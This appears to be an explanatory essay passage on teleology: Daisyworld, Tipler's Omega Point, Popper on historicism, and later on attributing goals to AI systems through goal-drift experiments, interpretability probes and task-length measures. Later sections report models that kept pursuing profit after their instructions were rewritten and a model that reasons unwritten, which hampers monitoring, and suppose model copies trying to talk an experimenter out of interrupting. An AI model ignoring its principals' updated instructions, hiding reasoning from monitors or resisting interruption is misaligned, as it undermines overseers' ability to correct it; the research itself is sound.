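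Both colours grow best at 22.5 °C and don't grow at all below 5 °C or above 40 °C. Their growth rate β at a local temperature T is

β = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)²

The area a that one colour covers changes at the rate

a (xβ − γ)

where x is the share of the planet that is still bare and γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3. A colour spreads if xβ is above 0.3 and shrinks if it is below.

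If both colours persist in a steady state, xβ must equal 0.3 for each. They compete for the same bare ground, so they must have the same growth rate. But black patches absorb more sunlight, so they are 10 degrees warmer than white ones with the values Watson and Lovelock chose. Two patches at different temperatures can grow equally fast only if one is as far above 22.5 °C as the other is below it. The black patches must therefore be at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is. The growth rate is then about 0.92, and daisies cover about 67 per cent of the planet.

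Now suppose the sun becomes 5 per cent brighter than its standard brightness of 1. Before the daisies respond, every patch warms by about 3.6 degrees. The growth rate drops to about 0.76 on the black patches, which are now further from the best temperature, and rises to about 0.99 on the white patches, which are now closer to it. White daisies therefore spread and black ones die back, so the planet reflects more light and cools until the black patches are back at 27.5 °C and the white patches at 17.5 °C.

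| Brightness of the sun | Planet's temperature without daisies | Planet's temperature with daisies | Black daisies | White daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 10% | 58% |

In *Daisyworld*, a review of work on the model, Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) report that both colours of daisy survive when the sun's brightness is between 0.75 and 1.38. Over this range, a bare planet would warm from about 6 °C to about 52 °C, but a planet with daisies gets slightly cooler as the sun gets brighter. An observer who took the planet's average temperature to be its goal would see that goal drift, because it is the temperature of each kind of patch that stays fixed.

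Watson and Lovelock then tried to break the regulation by adding white clouds that form only above black daisies, so that black daisies cool the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature fairly steady. The regulation depends mainly on the shape of the growth curve. Whichever way the daisies push the temperature, pushing it further eventually slows their own growth.

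Daisyworld therefore answers the objection that a planet can't regulate itself without foresight. But without foresight, it can't prepare for a sun that becomes too bright even for white daisies. When that happens, all the daisies die and the temperature jumps, and the sun then has to become much dimmer before they can return. A planner who saw this coming could breed paler daisies or build mirrors, but the daisies respond only to the current temperature.

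The model doesn't show that the Earth works the same way. Wood and colleagues call it a special case, because a daisy that warms or cools its own patch also changes the planet's temperature in the same direction. In the real world, what helps an organism often has no such connection with what helps the planet. Dawkins also objected that some daisies would "cheat" by not making pigment while others kept the climate steady. Lovelock added grey daisies that grew faster because they made no pigment, and they made little difference. They do well near the optimum temperature, but the other colours outcompete them away from it.

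Other additions to Daisyworld disrupt its temperature regulation more. In one version, Keeling introduced a plant as dark as the black daisies that grows best at 33 °C. It displaces the black daisies, warms the planet until the white ones die, and then dies out too. Robertson and Robinson let daisies gradually change their preferred temperature to match their surroundings, and even slow adaptation weakened the regulation. Critics replied that these daisies could end up thriving near absolute zero. Limiting how far the daisies could adapt restored some regulation. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that random mutation followed by natural selection can even widen the range of temperatures over which the planet regulates itself. The outcome depends on which traits can evolve, and we can't learn from Daisyworld which ones did on Earth.

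Doolittle, one of the original critics, later argued that planets might undergo a kind of selection without reproducing, because life lasts longer on some than on others. Suppose 1,000 planets have life, which happens to stabilise the climate on ten. Life on these ten has a 5 per cent chance of dying out every 100 million years, while life on the others has a 50 per cent chance. After a billion years, about six of the ten and one of the other 990 will still have life. Most living planets would then have a stable climate, although life didn't evolve in order to stabilise it. Timothy Lenton and others have suggested that something similar can happen on a single planet, as unstable ecosystems collapse and stable ones last. Selection by survival alone can favour good arrangements that arise by luck, but it can't improve them step by step, as natural selection does when organisms reproduce.

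### Intelligent life at the end of the universe

Tipler's theory may be the closest published relative of the argument from foresight, because in it intelligent beings bring about the universe's final condition. In 1986, he and John Barrow proposed the *Final Anthropic Principle*, which says that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe. As Vidal recounts in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), they added that "once it comes into existence, it will never die out". Tipler later developed this into a theory of a final point, which he called the Omega Point, as Teilhard had. His argument runs as follows:

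1. Quantum mechanics requires *unitarity*, which means that the state of the universe at one time determines its state at every other time, past or future.
2. A black hole that evaporated completely would violate unitarity. If the universe expanded forever, black holes would evaporate completely, so it must eventually stop expanding and collapse.
3. If the collapse produced *event horizons*, boundaries that signals can't cross, the universe's entropy (roughly, its disorder) would have to fall to zero. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, so there can't be any horizons, and the universe must end in a single point.
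4. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless something steers it. Life needs such a collapse in order to survive, so intelligent life must exist until the end and steer the universe to the final point.

Tipler has defended a weaker and a stronger claim. In an interview with the science writer John Horgan, he said that his 1994 book only worked out what would follow if life survived to the end of time (Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*). In a collapsing universe, beings who wanted to survive would have to take control of all of it and remove the horizons early enough, which is pre-stabilisation on the largest possible scale. Tipler's stronger claim, which he now says he can prove, is that life will succeed. Life's need to survive doesn't guarantee that it will, but Tipler argues that the laws of physics do. The stronger claim therefore depends on every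 step of his proof.

He also argues that unitarity is itself a form of teleology, because if the future determines the past as fully as the past determines the future, we can explain events by their final causes. But unitarity gives the final state no special role. If a clock hand moves forward five hours every day, we can work out where it is today from its position on the final day, or equally well from its position next Tuesday.

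Unitarity also makes it harder for a world to converge on one fixed state. If we can always calculate the past from the future, two universes that differ today can never reach exactly the same state. Even if Tipler is right that all universes end in a point, the information in them would grow without limit on the way, so they would never come to rest. He told Horgan that he hates the idea of a "static utopia" and expects life to have an infinite number of things to do.

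In *Colonising the Galaxies*, Oppy tests the theory's assumptions and rejects most of them. Near the end of a collapse, the heat would tear apart even protons and neutrons, and it is hard to see how anything could store information or stay alive. Event horizons seem to exist already, around black holes. Oppy adds that the Omega Point is a mathematical boundary, not a moment in the universe's history. Information may increase without limit as the universe approaches this boundary, but that doesn't mean anyone ever has an infinite amount.

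The second step is also in dispute. Tipler reports that many physicists, including Martin Rees, don't accept that a black hole's complete evaporation would violate unitarity. If they are right, this argument gives no reason why the universe must collapse.

Astronomers found in 1998 that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Tipler had predicted a period of acceleration during the collapse instead, and he told Horgan that this was the worst mistake of his life. He now proposes that our descendants will stop the acceleration by turning matter into energy, which would remove what he takes to be its cause. They could travel only about 10 billion light years, so other civilisations would have to do the same everywhere else. Tipler concludes that these civilisations must exist. We have no other evidence of them, so the theory now depends on many unseen planners instead of one.

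The evidence for cosmic acceleration no longer depends only on supernovae. Herold, Addison and Riess (2026), in *Model-independent and reconstruction-free evidence for cosmic acceleration from DESI baryon acoustic oscillations*, found evidence for it in a pattern in the spacing of galaxies, without making assumptions about gravity or what the universe contains. If space is flat, a universe that had never accelerated would produce signs this strong at most about one time in 120 by their weakest measure, and one time in 48,000 by their strongest.

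The current acceleration of the universe's expansion doesn't prove that it will expand forever. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, studied a model in which the energy that drives the acceleration changes over time. Given his data and starting assumptions, the universe in this model has a 93.8 per cent probability of eventually collapsing, although the version that best fits the data doesn't collapse. Such a collapse would meet one of Tipler's conditions, but it would happen whether or not anyone was alive to steer it.

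### Popper on predicting history

Karl Popper used the word *historicism* for approaches to social science that aim to predict the course of history. He had long thought that historicism was a poor method, but in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he said he could now refute it by logic alone. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument in five statements, which we can put as follows:

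1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, we can't predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can't be a theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore, historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The first statement is easy to accept. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and within seven years it had changed war and diplomacy. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted the atomic bombings of August 1945 without predicting some of the physics.

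Popper supported the second by arguing that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow, just as the mathematician couldn't foresee her own proof. He thought this applied to any predictor, including a machine, and to any group of predictors that exchange results. A society therefore can't predict its own future knowledge.

Some critics think Popper chose the wrong opponents. A Mises Wire article describes the objection that Marx wrote about tendencies, not inevitable outcomes. McDonough argues that Popper does refute certain "scientific" forms of historicism, which means other forms may still be tenable. Sandberg's (2021) talk on predicting the long-run future, *Popper vs macrohistory*, also discusses where Popper's critique goes too far.

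The weakest step is from the second statement to the third. Knowledge may influence history strongly without influencing every part of it, and we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the route. If energy is always conserved, nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, whatever else they discover. If civilisation survives, people in a hundred years will probably know more digits of π than we do, though we can't say what those digits are. We can expect a strong chess player to beat a beginner even if we can't predict the moves.

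These predictions work because almost no discovery that people might make would change the outcome. Many large historical predictions don't meet this condition. A prediction that a country will run out of water in fifty years would fail if someone found a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, and the prediction itself might lead people to look for one. To predict the end of history, we would have to show that no discovery could lead people away from it and that nobody would prevent it on purpose.

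Popper's argument also limits premise 1 of the argument from foresight. An agent that is still learning can make plans for any future date, but it can't know everything it will have learned by then. Its plans have to leave room for discoveries, which may give it reason to abandon a state it had expected to keep. This limit would disappear if the agent had nothing important left to learn, as might happen after the kind of lock-in MacAskill describes.

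### What changes when someone is planning

Some critics of these claims argue that no planner exists, others that no single end exists, and others that a mechanism explains the pattern. Adding a planner affects each objection differently.

Nobody plans evolution, which is a good reply to orthogenesis but not to the argument from foresight, because premise 1 assumes a planner. The reply can still apply to a world with many planners. Billions of people make plans, but nobody plans history as a whole, and the result may be something none of them wanted, like the water that two rivals held at 10 units. The argument needs one agent, or a group acting together, to control most of what happens.

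The objection that there is no single end is just as strong if a planner exists. In Gould's account, lineages diverge because nothing makes them converge. A planner could make them converge, but it could also want them to keep diverging.

A mechanism can make it unnecessary to explain a result by a purpose. In Daisyworld, for example, the growth of the daisies fully explains the steady temperature. If someone is planning, though, her forecasts and decisions are part of the mechanism, so we can still explain the result by her purpose, but that doesn't show that her world will reach a fixed end state.

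A simpler mechanism may also produce the outcome even when a planner is present. A gardener on Daisyworld who wants the temperature to stay as it is would have nothing to do while the daisies can keep it steady, and the temperature record would be the same without her. Her foresight would make a difference only as the sun became too bright for the daisies, when she could put up mirrors before they died.

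## Attributing goals to AI systems

A temperature record can't show whether a gardener is at work on Daisyworld. An observer of an AI system can gather more evidence, because she can change the system's task, run it again from the same starting point and inspect its internal calculations. Even so, researchers disagree about whether "the model wants to finish the job" describes anything in the system. A program and its input produce each output, so nobody suspects that a later event causes an earlier one. In AI, the teleology objection is instead that talk of a goal may add nothing to this explanation, and may be only a bias or a handy shorthand. Okasha raises the same question about goals in biology.

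### Predicting the win without the moves

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that attributing a goal to a system adds something. He couldn't predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves without playing as well as Kasparov himself, but he could predict that Kasparov would beat a weaker player.

Suppose an observer of a chess game thinks Kasparov is equally likely to make any of four moves at every turn. He would be just as unsure about the next move of a player who chose by rolling a four-sided die. Yet he expects Kasparov to win and the die-roller to lose, because he believes Kasparov is skilled and trying to win. He couldn't predict the winner from his guesses about the moves alone.

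A chess program's goal is easy to identify, because the rules define winning and the game ends when a player wins. With other AI systems, an observer often has to infer both the system's goal and how well it can achieve that goal from the same behaviour. Some goals, such as keeping two towns supplied with water, also have no end point at which they are completed.

### Wanting in a behavioural sense

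Nate Soares applied a similar idea to AI in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He means this in a behaviourist sense, with no claim about the AI's inner states. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably begin to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

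Soares argues that systems skilled at long tasks tend to want things in this sense. Long real-world projects run into obstacles that no plan covers. A system that switched targets at each obstacle wouldn't finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. He considers this link almost tautological. He adds that the target need not be the one the designers trained for. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans wanted food, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control.

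Soares's definition of wanting is close to persistence and plasticity, so a marble in a bowl meets it slightly. He can accept this, because he treats wanting as a matter of degree and a marble overcomes very few kinds of obstacles.

His critics on LessWrong mostly objected to what he might infer from the definition. Suppose a system gives good plans for X when a user asks for X, and equally good plans for Y when asked for Y. It adapts to obstacles in both cases, so by the definition it "wants" X and then "wants" Y. But the user controls what it wants, whereas the usual arguments about dangerous AI depend on a want that people can't easily change or test. Another critic pointed out that a chess program plans well but does nothing to stop someone tipping over the board.

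Defenders replied that a want is still a want even if someone can change it by typing a new request. Some added that whether a system has a goal depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. A language model that only answers questions may have no goal of its own, but if a simple program keeps asking it for the next step toward X and carries out the answers, the combined system steers toward X. The same issue arises with Samengo's demon and a box of gas.

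A later reviewer of the post agreed that long tasks and wanting are linked, but denied that this settles how dangerous such systems are. An AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and it could choose integrity when the two conflict.

For the argument from foresight, how long a want lasts matters as much as how strong it is. An agent that completes a hundred projects may steer toward a hundred different end states in turn. Soares's claim, if true, implies that the agent has a target during each project, but Premise 4 requires a target that outlasts all of them.

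### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Some theorems in decision theory imply that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising expected utility. People had inferred from this that advanced AI systems would pursue goals. Shah replied that every behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches as it does and 0 to all others.

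The usual answer is to judge a proposed goal by how much behavior it explains relative to its length. Suppose a robot makes 20 moves on a 15-by-15 grid, each in one of four directions. Listing the moves takes 40 bits (yes-or-no answers). Naming one of the 225 squares as its destination takes about 8 bits, and if only one shortest route leads there, the destination determines all 20 moves. It also predicts what the robot will do from a different start. A utility function that rewards those 20 moves is as long as the list and doesn't help predict any other moves.

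This answer makes it meaningful to say that an AI system has a goal, because the claim can now be false. Accepting it also means accepting Shah's main point, because the theorems alone no longer imply that a system has a goal in the useful sense, and someone has to show that a short description fits the system.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) worked out a related result in detail in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer may choose to treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. She then looks for an imaginary environment, and an event in it that counts as success, for which exactly this behaviour would make success as likely as possible. The environment represents what the system "believes", and the success event represents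 what it "wants".

They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, then all behaviour is optimal. They also prove that an interpretation can single out a system's behaviour as the only optimal one if and only if the system is deterministic. Suppose each step has a one-in-two chance of bringing success as long as a deterministic system has never departed from its actual behaviour, and no chance after any departure. Only the system's actual behaviour is then optimal. A system that tosses a coin to choose between left and right can be optimal only if the two are equally good, in which case always going left would also be optimal.

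An agent with limited memory can do better by choosing at random than by always making the same choice. Suppose a driver must turn at the second of two identical junctions and can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns, she turns too early, and if she never turns, she misses the road. Her best option is to turn with a probability of one half at each junction, which gives her a one-in-four chance of taking the right road.

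The theorist's interpretation also has to remain consistent as the system acts. McGregor and colleagues show that it can, although the update is odd. Suppose a robot may open two boxes, and the theorist interprets it as believing that there is a 60 per cent chance that a prize is in box A and a 40 per cent chance that it is in box B. The robot succeeds if it opens the box with the prize, but it gets no signal that it has succeeded. It opens A and then B. Since it learned nothing from opening A, ordinary updating would leave the odds at 60 to 40 and make opening B look like a mistake. To make sense of the second move, the theorist must update as though the first had failed. This is harmless, because if the prize was in A, the robot has already succeeded and its next move makes no difference.

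The result makes Shah's observation precise. It is too easy to treat a system consistently as an agent for this to be evidence that the system has a goal.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Researchers have tried to measure how well a goal fits a system's behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that its decisions can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese scores highest, and one that wanders at random scores lowest.

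Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no such measure is objective. If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that searches for cheese looks the same as one that doesn't care, as with Scheffler's cat. Even when the cheese is there, the mouse might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food before nightfall. With two mice, one may walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and an observer can't tell this from a poor sense of smell without modelling what each mouse expects of the other. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

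Some of these problems have partial answers. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't count as directed toward something it can't affect, so we can't attribute the goal of getting cheese to a stone. Everitt and colleagues first measure what a system is able to do, then how much of that ability it uses for a task, which distinguishes lacking an ability from not using it. An experimenter can also replace the cheese with bread, which separates some candidate goals but never all of them.

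A measure of fit can still be objective once the observer has chosen the goals to compare. How much the choice matters is clear from a method that Xu and Rivera (2024) set out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. It has four steps:

1. Draw policies at random from all possible policies.
2. Draw reward functions at random and find a policy that is nearly the best for each.
3. For the policy under study, divide its probability under step 2 by its probability under step 1.
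4. Since nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large system, train a classifier to guess which step a policy came from. If it gives a probability p for step 2, the ratio is p/(1 − p).

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and in each the agent can stay or switch, which gives it four possible policies. If rewards depend only on the state, the best policy is always to go to the better state and stay there.

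| Policy | Probability when drawn at random | Probability when best for random rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to B and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Stay wherever it starts | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep switching | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

On this measure, an agent that never settles has no goal. But Xu and Rivera also allow rewards for moves. Suppose each of the four moves gets an independent reward from the same normal distribution, and the agent cares about its long-run average reward. Switching forever is then the best policy about 30 per cent of the time, and the ratio for an agent that does so rises from 0 to about 1.2, although its behaviour is the same. An observer who considers only goals about states will find that every goal-directed agent in this world comes to rest, because her restriction to such goals already assumes this.

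Xu and Rivera tested the method on 10,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions. The classifier's most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put. An agent pursuing a goal stays put in few states, whereas a random policy does so in states throughout its world.

They then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on one random token per text, as a stand-in for goals that are rarely rewarded. A classifier could largely use internal activity to tell the two groups apart, even when the copies had trained on different mathematics problems. The classifier detected a difference in training, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a difference amounts to having a goal, and the experiment doesn't resolve their doubt.

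### Looking for the goal inside

Okasha's best candidate for a real goal was an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for something like this in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a marked square one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and in layout from open floors to mazes. There were ten grids of each kind, and the model did ten runs on each grid.

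The model made the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run.

The model also collected keys it didn't need. When the door was gone but the key was still there, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who watched only these runs might conclude that its goal was to collect keys.

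Arghal and colleagues then trained small networks, called *probes*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better kind of probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, its best guess for the goal's location was less than two squares off on average. They then compared the model's moves with the reconstructed grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. When making those moves, the model may have been pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture of where things were. A purely behavioural test would have counted them as a lack of direction.

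Another set of probes was used to predict the model's upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned about the problem, the best of them predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Before it had reasoned, they predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. So the model holds some information about a route several steps ahead, though much less than a full plan. The probes may miss some of the information it holds.

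The evidence is weakest on causation. Altering the activity at single layers didn't change the model's choices. Arghal and colleagues changed them only by altering all the layers together, at certain points in the text. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the study supports the first half of Okasha's condition better than the second. The model's goal also came from its instructions, and was a single square where the task ended. The study leaves open whether a model with no assigned destination would have one of its own.

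### One goal behind all the others

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist objected to an assumption he found throughout writing on AI risk, that an advanced AI would have one final goal that never changed and governed every use of its abilities. He called such a system a "wrapper-mind" because the goal is wrapped around everything else. He accepted that a capable system must be good at pursuing many particular aims, but he couldn't find an argument that one fixed aim must govern them all. Humans, the only general intelligences we know well, don't seem to have such an aim.

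The most common answer is the finality argument, but that explains only why a wrapper-mind would remain one, not why a system would become one. An agent with several drives, like the homeostatic agents discussed earlier, might protect all of them or let some go. One reader of Soares's post compared many human wants to an apple pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without anyone trying to keep it going forever.

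Experiments on *goal drift* test a more modest kind of fixity, whether a language model sticks to a goal it has been given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The models then received news stories and emails that pushed them toward the opposite aim but contained no instruction to change. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that a model invested in line with its goal. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

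All four models drifted from their goals. When the instructions stated the goal only once, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Telling the model that this was its only goal reduced drift substantially. With this kind of help, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

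Later models did much better under the same pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 rounds in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then let these models take over a fund that an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already moved away from its goal. Several continued in the wrong direction. Some identified the correct goal and put new money into the right shares, but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests.

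In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 rounds, then rewrote its original instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. From their behaviour alone, these two models would seem to have the most firmly fixed goals. But Qwen3-235B had also adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift when it took over the fund. A tendency to continue whatever pattern the transcript contains would explain both results more simply than a goal the model is defending.

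Training might fix goals more deeply than instructions can. Anthropic tries to give its Claude models a stable character, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that these efforts often change a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a model's aims as a programmer differ from its aims in conversation, no single aim that we can observe governs both. A deeper goal could explain the difference, as a defender of the wrapper-mind might argue. But unless that goal helps us predict the model's behaviour in some third context, attributing it to the model is as uninformative as attributing a goal to Shah's twitching robot.

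Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to learn a model's aims by reading what it writes, and is one reason his team at Anthropic is developing ways to monitor its internal activity directly.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how models fail. They ran each model many times on the same problem and divided its error into two parts:

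error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. Suppose the right water level is 10. A system that outputs 14 every time has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A system that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

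They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

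Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

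This counts against the view that a system fails because it steadily pursues some other end, but only for the tasks in the study, where the designers knew the right answer and had specified it properly. Hägele and colleagues say that if developers train a model toward a badly chosen target, bias could come to dominate, since a more capable model would hit the wrong target more reliably.

They also expect incoherence on theoretical grounds, because only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complicated system could change over time optimise one fixed quantity. This is true, but systems that play legal chess are also a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems, and training produces those without much trouble. Their stronger argument is that random errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging four independent attempts, for example, cuts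 the variance to a quarter, but a system acting in the world often can't take back a step and try again.

Soares makes the same observation about successful systems, which complete long tasks because they correct their course. His account is compatible with the incoherence figures because those describe only a model's errors. A model could steer to its target in 95 runs out of 100 and fail in an unrelated way in each of the other five. Its error-incoherence would be high, but it would still be strongly goal-directed in Soares's sense.

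### Task length and planning horizon

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the *time horizon*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes it as the time humans need for software tasks that an AI completes with 50 per cent probability. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued at that rate, the time horizon would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years.

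The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how far ahead an agent plans, so a longer time horizon doesn't by itself show progress toward premise 1. Suppose a program has 200 faults, and a person needs eight minutes to find and repair each one, or about 27 hours in all. An agent can finish the job without looking more than one repair ahead, by running the tests, repairing the first fault it sees and running the tests again. In contrast, someone who spends ten minutes deciding whether to build a spillway may be considering floods a century away.

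The time horizon isn't even a uniform measure of difficulty. Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Progress also depends on the kind of task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A planner with no one to check its work would need the kind of judgement this task requires, since nobody can test today whether a plan for the next century is right.

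The time horizon also doesn't show whether a system's goal is fixed. Each task comes with its own goal and ends when the system has met it or failed. A system that adopts a new goal for each task and drops it afterwards gets the same score as one that secretly serves a single goal throughout. A long time horizon is still good evidence that a system can keep to a goal for the length of a task, which is roughly what Soares's definition requires.

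### Conversations that drift to the same themes

Language models also provide a case of convergence without apparent planning. For the system card of Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic let copies of the model talk to each other with little or no instruction. In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to philosophical questions about consciousness and their own existence. Most then moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity and spiritual language, and some ended in strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not deliberately trained the model to do this. The same themes appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, in which the model had been given a particular task or role.

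A slight bias in each reply is enough to bring the copies to this state, though an observer might say that they were trying to reach it. Suppose that a reply on an ordinary subject has a 5 per cent chance of turning to spiritual themes, and a reply on spiritual themes has a 1 per cent chance of turning back. After 30 replies, about 70 per cent of conversations will be on spiritual themes, and in the long run about 83 per cent. This process involves no foresight, because each reply depends only on the one before it.

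Real models respond to the whole conversation, which could make the pull stronger. Each reply becomes part of the text that the other copy continues, and because both copies have the same biases, neither corrects the other. Some funds kept drifting after a new model took over, which suggests that language models continue patterns they find in a transcript.

An experimenter could test for something more than a bias by telling both copies that she will interrupt them in ten turns with a tax problem. If they only have a bias, they will solve the problem when it arrives and then drift back to the spiritual themes at about the usual rate. If they are steering toward those themes, they might hurry to reach them before the interruption, or try to talk her out of interrupting.
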